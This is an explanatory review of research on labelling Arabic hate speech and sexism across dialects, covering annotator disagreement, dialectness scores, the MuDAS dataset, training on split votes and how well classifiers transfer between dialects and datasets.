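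The YouTube dataset allows more reanalysis, because the nationalities of its three annotators are known and their individual labels are available. A researcher could identify the Egyptian, Iraqi and Libyan comments and check whether the annotator who spoke the comment's dialect natively was more often the one who disagreed with the other two. But with only one annotator from each country, the researcher could not separate the effect of dialect from that of personal strictness.

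The reanalysis also lacks a comparison group of native speakers. In his thesis, Keleg writes that he sees no inherent reason why strongly dialectal texts should be harder for people who speak the dialect. That seems reasonable for vocabulary, but less so if dialectal texts contain more irony or borderline insults. Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited native speakers, who still disagreed on 34% of the comments in their own dialects when judging sexism.

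### Assigning texts to annotators by score

After the two annotator experiments of 2022, the researchers recommended identifying the dialect of every text and sending it to native speakers of that dialect. Keleg and colleagues point out that this is difficult because automatic dialect identification is unreliable, many sentences are natural in several dialects, and speakers of some dialects are hard to find on crowdsourcing sites.

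Lists of typical words are a poor substitute. Keleg and colleagues (2025) found 60 tweets containing words from a published list of distinctively Egyptian vocabulary. Egyptian annotators accepted only 36 as Egyptian, and just 21 were acceptable only in Egypt.

The reanalysis suggests a cheaper rule, which Keleg (2025), in *Incorporating Sociolinguistic Theories for a Better Modeling of the Arabic Varieties*, a talk at Cardiff University, presented as version 1.1 of the earlier advice:

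1. Score every text with the ALDi model.
2. Give texts close to MSA to any Arabic speaker.
3. Identify the dialect of the high-scoring texts and give these priority when assigning native speakers.

The rule relies on dialect identification only where it is likely to work best, since people agree more about the dialect of strongly dialectal sentences. Some identification mistakes would also be harmless. In a test that Keleg describes in his thesis, 66% of a dialect identifier's apparent errors were sentences valid in both the dialect it chose and the recorded one, so a speaker of either dialect could have labelled them.

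Keleg and colleagues treat texts scoring below 0.1 as MSA but don't say where "high" begins. If every text at 0.1 or above needs a native speaker, the cost for the three harm datasets is as follows:

| Dataset | Below 0.1 | Any Arabic speaker | Native speaker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted Comments | 62.57% | 19,800 | 11,900 |
| MPOLD | 27.82% | 1,100 | 2,900 |
| YouTube | 10.24% | 1,500 | 13,500 |

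With three labels per comment, the Deleted Comments Dataset would need about 36,000 labels from native speakers instead of 95,000. But dialectness made almost no difference to overall agreement in this dataset, so it is unclear how much those 36,000 labels would improve it. In the YouTube dataset, where agreement fell as dialectness rose, the rule would save native speakers only a tenth of the work. A higher cut-off would save more but risk giving other annotators texts they can't fully follow.

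A cut-off of 0.1 will let some dialectal comments into the group for any Arabic speaker, because the model's typical error on reader comments is 0.19, nearly twice the cut-off. The cut-off would be strict if applied to human ratings. When three people rate a text, its average can be below 0.1 only if all three call it MSA, because a single "a little dialectal" rating brings it to 0.11.

A low score also doesn't guarantee that every Arab will read a text the same way. The written word *ḥd* means "someone" in Egyptian and "limit" in MSA. Keleg and colleagues warn that a sentence can be valid in several dialects and mean different things in them. Sending MSA comments to any Arabic speaker makes sense only if comprehension is the sole concern. Where communities judge by different norms, the label will depend on who receives the comment.

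Nobody appears to have tested the rule by late 2026. In his thesis, Keleg outlines a direct test in which speakers and non-speakers of a dialect label the same set of texts, which vary in ALDi level. If comprehension is the problem, agreement among the non-speakers should fall as dialectness rises, while agreement among the speakers should stay level. To test the cost saving as well, researchers would need people from several countries to label the texts scoring below 0.1, and would then check whether the labeler's nationality affects the label.

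## Sexism labels from native speakers of three dialects

Keleg and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers for their reanalysis. MuDAS (Multi-Dialect Arabic Sexism), a dataset that Bazaid and Zubiaga published in November 2026, partly provides one. It contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, with the individual votes of three native speakers on each. The annotators disagreed on about a third of the comments, but not noticeably more often on strongly dialectal ones. This is consistent with dialect causing disagreement mainly among people who don't speak it. But every annotator labelled only their own dialect, so the study can't show how speakers of other dialects would have labelled the comments.

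### Recruitment and hidden checks

Bazaid and Zubiaga hired annotators through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. In a first pilot they asked only about country of residence. Some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. One of these participants was of another nationality, and another was born and lived outside the region. For the main study, annotators had to be citizens of the country, born there and still living there. For each dialect, two men and one woman, aged 20 to 31, labelled all the comments.

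The pilot suggests that outsiders may label differently, but there are no figures for this. The stricter rules may also have raised agreement in the final groups simply by excluding people who disagreed with the rest.

The comments came from 68 YouTube videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's clothing. The researchers chose videos by topic rather than searching for insults, so they got sexist and harmless comments from the same discussions. A small language model flagged 17% of the 77,603 collected comments as likely sexist, and the researchers oversampled these to make up 42% of the sample for annotation. The share of sexist comments in MuDAS is therefore much higher than on YouTube. Annotators also said whether each comment was in their own dialect, and the researchers dropped 739 comments that fewer than two of the three annotators recognised as theirs.

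Under the guidelines, a comment was sexist if it belittled or discriminated against women, repeated stereotypes about them, or excused harm done to them. This included "benevolent" sexism, such as calling a woman a jewel that a man must guard. Annotators labeled each comment either "sexist" or "not sexist".

To catch careless work, Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with obvious answers among the others. Each annotator got at least 95.3% of these right. When 96 comments came up again in a later batch, annotators gave the same answer 93.4% of the time. If the changed answers were random slips, they would make three annotators disagree on about 10% of comments. The annotators disagreed on 34.1%, so carelessness probably explains less than a third of the disagreement.

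### Where native speakers disagreed

The table shows how the annotators' votes split in each dialect. It also reports Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of annotators and so works for groups of three.

| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,257 | 2,149 | 2,325 |
| No votes for "sexist" | 37.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| One vote | 19.5% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Two votes | 18.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
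| Three votes | 24.4% | 20.1% | 28.0% |
| Contested (one or two votes) | 37.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Kappa | 0.486 | 0.565 | 0.533 |
| "Sexist" rate, lowest to highest annotator | 36.7–49.2% | 32.4–36.2% | 33.2–55.3% |

Kappa for the whole dataset is 0.532, almost the same as the 0.525 for ArMIS, in which Almanea and Poesio had three people with different religious outlooks label tweets in a mixture of dialects. Matching annotators to dialects doesn't guarantee high agreement on sexism. The comparison is rough, though, because the two projects used different texts and instructions.

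One Moroccan annotator labeled 33.2% of the comments sexist and another labeled 55.3%, so these two must have disagreed on at least 22.1% of them. That is nearly two thirds of the contested Moroccan comments. A difference in how much each person tolerates could therefore explain most of the Moroccan disagreement. It can't explain most of the Egyptian disagreement, because the Egyptian annotators often disagreed on which comments were sexist even though their overall rates were within four percentage points of one another.

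It would help to know what the annotators noticed in each comment. In HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 English posts, annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two annotators' highlights overlapped substantially. The researchers conclude that annotators mostly saw the same evidence but set different thresholds for hatred. That is plausible, but two people can highlight the same slur while only one of them understands that the writer is joking. Highlighting would be more informative with annotators from several Arabic dialects, because it could show whether a speaker of another dialect had missed the insult altogether.

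### Dialectness and contested comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared ALDi scores with annotator disagreement in their test data, a fifth of the comments in each dialect. Within each dialect, the correlation between a comment's score and whether annotators disagreed about it was between −0.03 and 0.09, and was not statistically significant in any of them. The Egyptian comments had the highest average score (0.747, against 0.600 for Moroccan and 0.485 for Saudi), but the Egyptian annotators agreed most often.

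When texts went to random annotators, agreement usually fell as dialectness rose. Agreement among native speakers shows no clear fall, which fits the view that mismatched annotators cause the drop, but the test sets are too small to rule out a modest fall. With about 450 comments in each, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.09 to be significant. In the older YouTube hate speech dataset, agreement fell by about 12 percentage points across the ALDi scale, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. A fall of that size could easily go undetected in MuDAS, but one as steep as the 25 to 41 points in the sarcasm datasets would probably have shown up. Scoring all 6,731 comments instead of the 1,347 in the test sets would give a much better answer with little extra effort.

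The high agreement among the three Egyptian annotators is weaker evidence than the correlations, because three other Egyptians might have agreed less and ALDi scores are not strictly comparable between dialects.

Even a large difference between native speakers and outsiders would not show what caused it. In *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, a position paper on Arab cultural diversity, Keleg (2025) names cultural differences as another plausible reason why agreement fell under random assignment. He recalls two quotations from Egyptian films that people had used sarcastically but annotators had marked as hate speech. A reader might understand every word of such a quotation without knowing the film. The MuDAS annotators grew up in the same country as the speakers of the dialect they labelled, so they had the cultural knowledge as well as the vocabulary.

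### Three ways to train on a split vote

Two of the three Saudi annotators labeled as sexist a comment saying "the wife's duty is obedience and raising the children". A developer training a classifier on this comment has to decide what to do with the third annotator's label. Bazaid and Zubiaga tried three options by further training two Arabic language models, AraBERT and MARBERT, on MuDAS.

The usual option is a hard label. The majority wins, the comment counts as sexist, and the model never sees that anyone disagreed. A soft label keeps the proportion of votes, so the target is two thirds. In both cases the model gives a probability p that the comment is sexist, and training reduces the penalty

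L = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

where t is the target. Under the hard label, t = 1, and the penalty is 0.40 for a prediction of 0.67 but only 0.05 for a prediction of 0.95. The model therefore learns to be as certain as possible. Under the soft label, t = 2/3, and the same predictions cost 0.64 and 1.03. Now the model does best by answering 0.67, and certainty is a mistake.

With annotator-level prediction, the model has a separate output for each annotator. Its targets for the Saudi comment are "sexist", "sexist" and "not sexist". The outputs share one underlying language model, so what it learns about Arabic from one annotator's labels helps it predict the others'. Unlike a soft label, this method records who dissented, so a model could learn, for example, that one annotator objects to remarks about obedience and another doesn't.

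Earlier English-language work gave some reason to expect improvements. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) had a model predict soft labels alongside ordinary ones when identifying parts of speech and word stems. Accuracy on parts of speech rose from 85.7% to 86.8%, and they suggested that soft labels help most with ambiguous items. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built a hate speech classifier with an output for each of 18 annotators. Taking a majority vote of the outputs raised F1 from 57.3 to 59.5. Disagreement between the outputs also matched disagreement between the annotators better than standard measures of model uncertainty did.

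Macro-F1 can't show whether a model has learned how people's votes were divided, because it uses only the majority label. Bazaid and Zubiaga therefore also measured the Manhattan distance, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, had used in a competition on learning from disagreement. For a yes-or-no label it is

distance = 2 × |s − ŝ|

where s is the share of annotators who voted "sexist" and ŝ is the model's prediction of that share. A prediction of 1 for the Saudi comment has a distance of 0.67, and a prediction of 0.6 has a distance of 0.13. But 0.6 would be a poor answer for a comment that all three annotators called sexist, with a distance of 0.8.

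The table gives results for models trained on all three dialects together. The last two columns show the change in distance compared with hard labels, so a negative number means the model moved closer to the annotators.

| Model and training | Macro-F1 | Contested comments | Unanimous comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT, hard labels | 0.771 | | |
| AraBERT, soft labels | 0.776 | −0.214 | +0.078 |
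| AraBERT, one output per annotator | 0.777 | −0.023 | −0.006 |
| MARBERT, hard labels | 0.759 | | |
| MARBERT, soft labels | 0.773 | −0.258 | +0.104 |
| MARBERT, one output per annotator | 0.770 | −0.086 | +0.004 |

No method clearly improved Macro-F1. Soft labels moved predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Because unanimous comments are more than twice as common, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The simplest explanation is that the models became less confident on both kinds of comment.

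With one output per annotator, the changes in the table are small, and only MARBERT's improvement on contested comments is statistically clear. For models trained only on Egyptian, however, the distance fell by about 0.11 on unanimous comments and rose by 0.09 to 0.14 on contested ones, the opposite of the usual soft-label effect. Part of the gain on unanimous comments may come from the scoring. If three outputs all vote "sexist", the predicted share is exactly 1, whereas a model that correctly predicts "sexist" with a single probability of 0.9 still has a distance of 0.2.

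None of the methods was good at finding the contested comments, which a moderation team might want to send to human reviewers. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often a model ranked a random contested comment as more doubtful than a random unanimous one. AraBERT and MARBERT did so 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 59% to 60% for a simple model based on word frequencies. On the Egyptian comments, AraBERT with soft labels marked 56% as contested, but only 25% were.

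English results on annotator-level prediction are mixed. Muhumuza and colleagues found that accuracy was 22 percentage points lower on contested posts than on agreed ones with hard or soft labels, and 28 points lower with one output per annotator. They averaged the model's outputs for 106 annotators on every post, which can hide a minority view even if the model has learned it. In MuDAS, the model predicted only the votes of the three people who had labelled the comment. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a compromise in which annotators who tend to agree share a model. This worked better than majority labels or individual models, but nine annotators are too few to form meaningful groups.

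### What the models got wrong

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and four language models built for Arabic, giving them instructions and a few labelled examples instead of further training. GPT-5.6 Terra and the two trained classifiers, using hard labels, were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones.

An annotator picked at random from the three disagrees with the majority on a third of contested comments, which may make the models' error rate there seem almost as low as a person's. A fourth annotator would probably disagree with the majority more often, because each of the three helped form it with their own vote. Bazaid and Zubiaga had no fourth annotator to compare the models with.

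GPT-5.6 Terra had a Macro-F1 of 0.799 on the combined test set, against 0.771 for AraBERT, but it made different mistakes. Between 71% and 86% of its errors were false positives. A single coder sorted 245 model errors by the kind of comment misjudged. Of the 89 harmless comments that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged and both classifiers got right, 35 were religious advice or instructions about modesty. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 "not sexist". One Egyptian comment told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. Another 22 of the 89 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law.

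The prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism, so a vague prompt doesn't explain all of this. When Bazaid and Zubiaga replaced that definition with one that didn't mention women, false positives on the combined test set rose from about 206 to 238, and many of the new ones were criticisms of men. The annotators had more guidance than the model, including examples of borderline comments. However, none of the guidelines' five categories of harmless comment mentions religious advice, so the annotators seem to have decided largely by themselves that it was harmless.

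This is the clearest sign in MuDAS of a difference in norms rather than comprehension. GPT-5.6 Terra could hardly have misunderstood a plain statement about the hijab. The prompt's definition of sexism covers discrimination and stereotypes, so someone who thinks that telling women how to dress is sexist could defend the model's answer. It is still an error for a platform that wants to follow these annotators' judgement. The annotators did label some comments that policed women's modesty as sexist, so they were not excusing everything religious or traditional.

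AraBERT and MARBERT more often missed sexism without obvious insults. They missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Of 73 sexist comments that only the classifiers missed, 21 generalised about women within a longer text and 20 prescribed or idealised a role for them. In one missed comment, an Egyptian pharmacist claimed that most psychiatric medication goes to "spinsters and divorced women". The classifiers may have relied heavily on insulting words because they had only about 1,500 training comments in each dialect.

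A model's labels can also match some annotators' labels more often than others'. On Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83–85% of the time with the two annotators who called more than half of them sexist, and 73% of the time with the one who called 35% sexist. The classifiers' agreement with the three annotators differed by at most three percentage points. A developer who used GPT-5.6 Terra in place of Moroccan annotators would get labels closer to those of the two stricter annotators.

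The Arabic models (ALLaM, Fanar, Jais-2 and Atlas-Chat) did worse. They labelled as sexist 27–52% of the comments that no annotator had. The best one scored 0.693 on the combined test set, slightly below the word-frequency model's 0.702, though the word-frequency model had trained on thousands of labelled comments and the Arabic models had at most 24 examples. When the Arabic models had to answer yes or no, they did better with English instructions than with Arabic ones in 30 of 32 comparisons, which suggests that difficulty with the task itself, and not just with the comments, lowered their scores.

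### Lower scores on Egyptian Arabic

All five prompted models did worse on the Egyptian comments than on the other two dialects on average. The gap in Macro-F1 was 0.073 for GPT-5.6 Terra and between 0.092 and 0.166 for the prompted Arabic models. For AraBERT and MARBERT, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

Bazaid and Zubiaga first checked whether the mix of comments explained the gap in scores, since the Egyptian test set had the fewest sexist comments and the fewest contested ones. They calculated each model's error rate at each level of annotator agreement across all three dialects, then used those rates to estimate what the model would score on each test set if only the mix mattered. The mix alone would produce a gap of at most 0.027.

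They then compared comments with different ALDi scores within each dialect. Error rates were highest in the most dialectal quarter for every model, but the increase over the least dialectal quarter was statistically clear only for ALLaM (12.5 percentage points) and Fanar (19.1). Those two may well have trouble understanding dialect. For GPT-5.6 Terra the increase was 0.7 points, so dialectness explains little of its Egyptian gap.

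Another possibility is that the Egyptian annotators had a higher threshold for calling a comment sexist. They used the label least often, and a model that flags too much will do worst where annotators flag least. Fanar labelled more than twice as many Egyptian comments sexist as the annotators' majority did. AraBERT and MARBERT learned from the Egyptian annotators' labels and could have picked up their threshold, which would explain why neither model had a clear gap between dialects. Or they may be better at Egyptian Arabic. MARBERT first learned from dialectal tweets, and it was the only model that did no worse on Egyptian than on the other dialects.

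Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have new Egyptian annotators label a random sample of the same comments. If the new annotators label many more of them sexist and the models' scores rise, the original three annotators were responsible for much of the gap. If the labels hardly change, the more likely causes are the comments themselves or how well the models process Egyptian.

### Separating dialect from annotators

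The same difficulty affects every comparison between dialects in MuDAS. The table shows the share of comments whose majority label is "sexist". Empty cells are combinations nobody has collected.

| | Saudi comments | Egyptian comments | Moroccan comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi annotators | 42.7% | | |
| Egyptian annotators | | 34.5% | |
| Moroccan annotators | | | 49.2% |

The Moroccan figure is almost 15 percentage points higher than the Egyptian one. Moroccans may have written more sexist comments under these videos, or the Moroccan annotators may have been quicker to call a comment sexist. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations. The language model that screened the comments beforehand provides a little outside evidence, because it judged all three dialects. It marked 15.0% of the Egyptian comments as sexist, 16.3% of the Moroccan and 18.6% of the Saudi. The Egyptian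 figure was again the lowest, but only 1.3 points below the Moroccan one. However, the model may not have understood the three dialects equally well.

Filling the empty cells would solve much of the problem. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) did this for English by having people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 posts, with five labels per post from each country. The majority labels of all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between two countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

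To check that these differences weren't just between individuals, Lee and colleagues repeatedly divided the labels into random groups of five, ignoring nationality. The random groups agreed with each other more than the average pair of countries did, by 2.58 standard deviations. There were 1,061 annotators, so a few unusual people could not have produced the result. A shared language therefore doesn't ensure shared judgements of hate speech, even when the dialects are much closer than Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic are.

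Bazaid and Zubiaga plan a similar step, in which annotators of the other two dialects will label some of each dialect's comments. If they use the same nine people, a permutation test of all three countries together could give a p-value as low as 0.004, because there are 280 ways to divide nine people into three groups of three. Comparing only the Egyptians and the Moroccans could not give a p-value below 0.05.

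A Moroccan who disagrees about an Egyptian comment may still have misunderstood it, so comments close to MSA would be the best place to look for differences in norms.

The training results don't show whether the three groups used the same standard. Classifiers trained on all three dialects together scored about 0.01 higher than classifiers trained on each dialect separately (0.771 against 0.761 for AraBERT, and 0.759 against 0.750 for MARBERT), but repeated runs of the same training also differed by that much. Combining the labels did no visible harm. This may be because the labels are compatible, or because a classifier can recognise a dialect from its vocabulary and learn a separate standard for each. Bazaid and Zubiaga have not yet trained a classifier on one dialect and tested it on the others.

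## Classifiers tested across dialects

Several teams have trained a classifier on some varieties of Arabic and tested it on another, which has not yet been done with MuDAS. Scores fall in most of these tests, but the largest falls come from differences between datasets, such as how much of each one is offensive. Other researchers train on every variety together and then score each one separately. This pooled test shows whether a classifier works equally well across varieties, but not whether labels transfer, because the classifier has already learned from labels in every variety.

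### Five varieties in one dataset

Charfi and colleagues ran a left-out test within a single dataset, ADHAR, so the guidelines, the topics and the balance of hateful and harmless tweets hardly changed. They trained a small neural network on the tweets in one variety and measured its accuracy on each of the others. The columns show the variety of the test tweets:

| Trained on | MSA | Gulf | Egyptian | Levantine | Maghrebi |
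|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Gulf | 0.70 | – | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Egyptian | 0.69 | 0.64 | – | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Levantine | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.73 | – | 0.68 |
| Maghrebi | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73 | – |

The average is 0.73, well below the 0.90 from training on all the varieties together. Some of that gap comes from having fewer examples, since each variety has about 850 tweets and the pooled network trained on nearly 3,200. Charfi and colleagues don't report how well a network trained on 850 Egyptian tweets does on other Egyptian tweets, so the loss due to dialect alone is unknown.

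Transfer between Gulf and Levantine was good in both directions, as one might expect of neighbouring dialects. But distance between dialects doesn't explain much else. Maghrebi was the best training set for both MSA and Egyptian, despite its reputation for being hard to understand, and the networks did as badly on MSA as on Maghrebi (0.70 on average).

The researchers' search method may have widened the gaps. They searched Twitter for 10 to 20 keywords per topic in each dialect, along with that dialect's slurs. The network worked from short strings of characters, so after training on Egyptian tweets it could do well on other Egyptian tweets by spotting the search terms, which would help little on Gulf tweets. Hateful tweets found another way might share more wording across dialects.

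The balance between hateful and harmless tweets is also uneven across countries within the Maghrebi group. Of the 303 Algerian tweets, 202 are hateful, compared with 35 of the 154 Tunisian ones. A classifier that recognised only the writer's country could label 62% of the Maghrebi tweets correctly.

### Moving classifiers between datasets

Most other left-out tests use datasets from different teams, so they change much more than the dialect. Husain and Uzuner (2021), in *Transfer Learning Approach for Arabic Offensive Language Detection System*, worked with AraBERT, which had learned its Arabic mostly from news in MSA. They trained it further on each of four datasets and tested each version on all four. Only one, L-HSAB, is limited to a single dialect group, with 5,846 Levantine tweets. OSACT has 10,000 tweets from a 2020 competition. The other two are the YouTube comments and the deleted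 Al Jazeera comments that Keleg and colleagues later reanalysed. The table gives Macro-F1, with the share of offensive texts in brackets:

| Trained on | Levantine tweets | OSACT tweets | YouTube | Al Jazeera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine tweets (38%) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| OSACT tweets (19%) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| YouTube (39%) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Al Jazeera (82%) | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

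The worst results all involve the Al Jazeera comments. The likely cause is that 82% of these comments are offensive. Dialect can't be the main reason, because most of them are close to MSA, the variety AraBERT handles best. The published scores imply that the classifier trained on Levantine tweets caught only about 27% of the offensive Al Jazeera comments. In the other direction, the classifier trained on Al Jazeera flagged about two thirds of the harmless Levantine tweets. The two classifiers were trained on different shares of offensive texts, and the two teams may also have judged offensiveness differently.

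The Levantine tweets and the YouTube comments make a fairer comparison, because their shares of offensive texts are nearly equal. The classifier trained on YouTube comments scored 0.05 lower on the Levantine tweets than the one trained on Levantine data. The loss in the other direction was 0.10, but the Levantine dataset is less than half the size of the YouTube one. The datasets also differ in platform and topic, so dialect may account for only part of either loss.

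Husain and Uzuner also trained one classifier on all four datasets together. It scored 0.84 on the Levantine tweets, 0.03 lower than the classifier trained on Levantine alone. They suggest that the score fell because the other datasets contain few Levantine words. The difference amounts to about 35 tweets in a single run. It may also reflect the share of offensive texts in the combined training data, which was 57% and could have biased the classifier toward flagging tweets. The classifier flagged 19.4% of the harmless Levantine tweets but missed only 8.7% of the offensive ones.

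Husain's dissertation, *Arabic Offensive Language Detection in Social Media* (2021), concludes that data in one dialect can substantially help detection in another, but data from one platform doesn't help on another. Husain and Uzuner (2022), in *Transfer Learning Across Arabic Dialects for Offensive Language Detection*, also found that transfer improved results for some dialects, including Tunisian and Egyptian. These gains come from adding data, so they don't contradict the losses in the table. A classifier can learn something useful from Egyptian labels and still do worse on Tunisian than one trained on Tunisian.

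*Detecting Hate Speech Across Arabic Dialects*, a thesis at the American University of Beirut, reported AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one. AUC depends only on the ranking, so neither the share of hateful texts nor the cut-off for calling a text hateful affects it. After training on parts of six datasets, AraBERT was tested on three it had never seen, which were apparently Levantine (AUC 0.91), Tunisian (0.93) and mixed (0.85).

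Those scores are good, and they suggest that a classifier often ranks the worse texts in a new dataset above the others even when its cut-off is wrong. A small labelled sample would then be enough to correct the cut-off. But the thesis held out datasets rather than dialects, so the six training datasets may well have included some Levantine or Tunisian. Its abstract also gives no AUC for classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset, so the loss from transfer can't be calculated. Still, Tunisian had the highest score, which is striking because it is often counted among the dialects furthest from MSA.

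*Content-Localization based Neural Machine Translation for Informal Dialectal Arabic* (2023) came closer to changing only the dialect. The researchers translated the same Spanish hate speech data into Gulf and Levantine Arabic, trained a classifier on each version and tested both on L-HSAB. The Gulf classifier was worse at detecting hate in Levantine than in its own dialect, and it missed some hateful tweets that the Levantine classifier caught. Since both versions had the same content, different topics or labels in the training data can't explain this. However, one translation may have been better than the other, and the classifiers were only 69% to 71% accurate on translated text like their own training data.

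Losses between Arabic datasets are modest compared with those between unrelated languages. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a hate speech classifier on each of 14 languages and tested it on all the others. On Arabic, the classifier trained on Arabic had an F1 of 91 out of 100, and the one trained on Chinese had 38. Linguistic similarity predicted transfer better than the size of the datasets or how far they overlapped in time. Size still mattered in some cases, such as Persian, where classifiers trained on about 9,000 Arabic or Indonesian posts did better than one trained on 2,060 Persian posts. If similarity has the same effect within Arabic, labels from a related dialect could be more useful than a very small set from the target dialect.

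### Lebanese politics in a Levantine dataset

The "L" in L-HSAB stands for "Levantine", but the dataset is mainly about Lebanon because its creators searched for tweets using Lebanese political keywords, as Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection*. The name of one Lebanese politician, Gebran Bassil, appears more than 1,000 times in its 5,846 tweets.

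They argue that a classifier trained on these tweets is likely to fail on Syrian, Jordanian and Palestinian Arabic. For example, *za'ran* (thugs) is a strong insult in Lebanon but a weaker one in Syria. *Shabbiha*, a word for pro-government militias, is loaded in Syria but may mean less to a Lebanese reader. A classifier could therefore miss Syrian abuse and flag harmless Syrian remarks. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of 54 Arabic datasets, also lists differences in offensive vocabulary as an obstacle to transfer between dialects.

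The argument is reasonable, but Haj Ahmed and colleagues didn't test it. They trained and scored all their classifiers on L-HSAB. The closest test is *DialectSentEval 2026* (2026), a sentiment analysis competition in which two teams found that models trained on Jordanian text transferred well to Lebanese. This result suggests that ordinary vocabulary isn't much of a barrier within the Levant, but it doesn't settle the question for hate speech, because words for liking or disliking something may be more widely shared than political insults.

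If a classifier trained on L-HSAB failed on Syrian tweets, the cause could be politics as much as dialect. A Lebanese tweet attacking Bassil and a Syrian tweet attacking a militia have different targets, even when they share the same grammar and most of the same words. To separate the two effects, researchers would need Lebanese and Syrian tweets about the same people and events.

### Pooled scores vary with the dataset

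*The dialects gap* (Abdelsamie, Azab and Hefny, 2026) tested a hate speech model trained jointly on five dialects. The model treats each dialect as a separate task but shares what it learns about language among them. It reached an F1 of 0.98 on Egyptian, 0.85 on Saudi, 0.84 on Levantine, 0.80 on Gulf and 0.76 on Algerian, and did better than models trained on a single task.

The labels came from different public datasets, so those figures don't show that Algerian is harder to classify than Egyptian. The Saudi and Gulf scores differ by 0.05, even though Saudi Arabic is usually counted as Gulf Arabic. Differences in labeling guidelines or topics can evidently produce gaps of that size between closely related dialects.

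The ranking of the dialects also changes between datasets. Egyptian had by far the highest score here but the lowest for most models in MuDAS, and Bazaid and Zubiaga could not fully explain that gap by the mix of comments or by how dialectal they were. If a dialect were difficult in itself, classifiers should do badly on it more consistently.

### Why Moroccan requests scored lower

ArabicDialectSafety offers a better pooled test, because one project wrote and labelled all its requests under the same guidelines. MARBERTv2, the best classifier that Zaghouani and colleagues tested, was weakest on Moroccan requests. About 60 of its 143 errors in telling safe from unsafe were on these requests, which make up a tenth of the test set. If the Moroccan part of the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, the classifier missed about 13% of the harmful Moroccan requests, compared with about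 2% of harmful requests overall.

Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that Moroccan vocabulary is more distant from the other varieties and that the model had seen too little of it, but the task was not equally hard in each variety. All the harmless Egyptian, Algerian and Palestinian requests are about adult content, for example a question about religious restrictions after marriage. Algerian and Palestinian have no harmful requests on that topic, so a classifier can get every answer right just by recognising the topic. The harmless Moroccan requests are about self-harm, harming others and harassment, topics that also include harmful requests, so recognising the topic is not enough.

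The next table shows how much this matters. "Topic alone" is the accuracy of a rule that gives each request the more common label for its topic and variety.

| Variety | Requests | Harmless | Topic alone | MARBERTv2 accuracy | MARBERTv2 Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 11,619 | 16% | 84% | 98% | 0.96 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 30% | 73% | 97% | 0.96 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 9% | 91% | 99% | 0.96 |
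| Palestinian | 1,601 | 25% | 100% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Algerian | 984 | 20% | 100% | 96% | 0.95 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 27% | 76% | 87% | 0.85 |

The high Algerian and Palestinian scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier judges harm in those dialects. A shortage of labelled examples could still be a cause of the Moroccan result, even though Algerian scored higher on fewer requests, because the Algerian test was much easier.

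An uneven test can't explain the Moroccan score by itself, though. Syrian has both harmless and harmful requests in the same three topics and in adult content. Topic alone is slightly less useful for telling them apart there than in Moroccan, yet the classifier reached 0.96. MSA's harmless requests are in the same three topics as Moroccan's, and the classifier also reached 0.96 there. Syrian and MSA both have many more training examples than Moroccan, but something else probably differs too.

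One possible explanation is that different teams wrote the requests. The Syrian team wrote the Syrian, MSA and Palestinian requests, which together make up 77% of the dataset and 78% of its harmless requests. A separate team wrote the Moroccan ones. The classifier therefore mostly learned the Syrian team's phrasing and where that team drew the line between safe and unsafe. One harmless Syrian request asks for activities that could calm a person who is self-harming. A harmless Moroccan request, filed under harming others, comes from someone who has cut a dress borrowed from her sister and wonders whether the sister will be upset. These requests reflect very different ideas of what counts as harmless, though two examples are too few to show that the teams differed consistently.

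Agreement figures don't help decide this. Zaghouani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for the kind of harm and 0.91 for the dialect, but they don't report it by team. Even perfect agreement among the Moroccan annotators would not show that they used the same standard as the Syrians.

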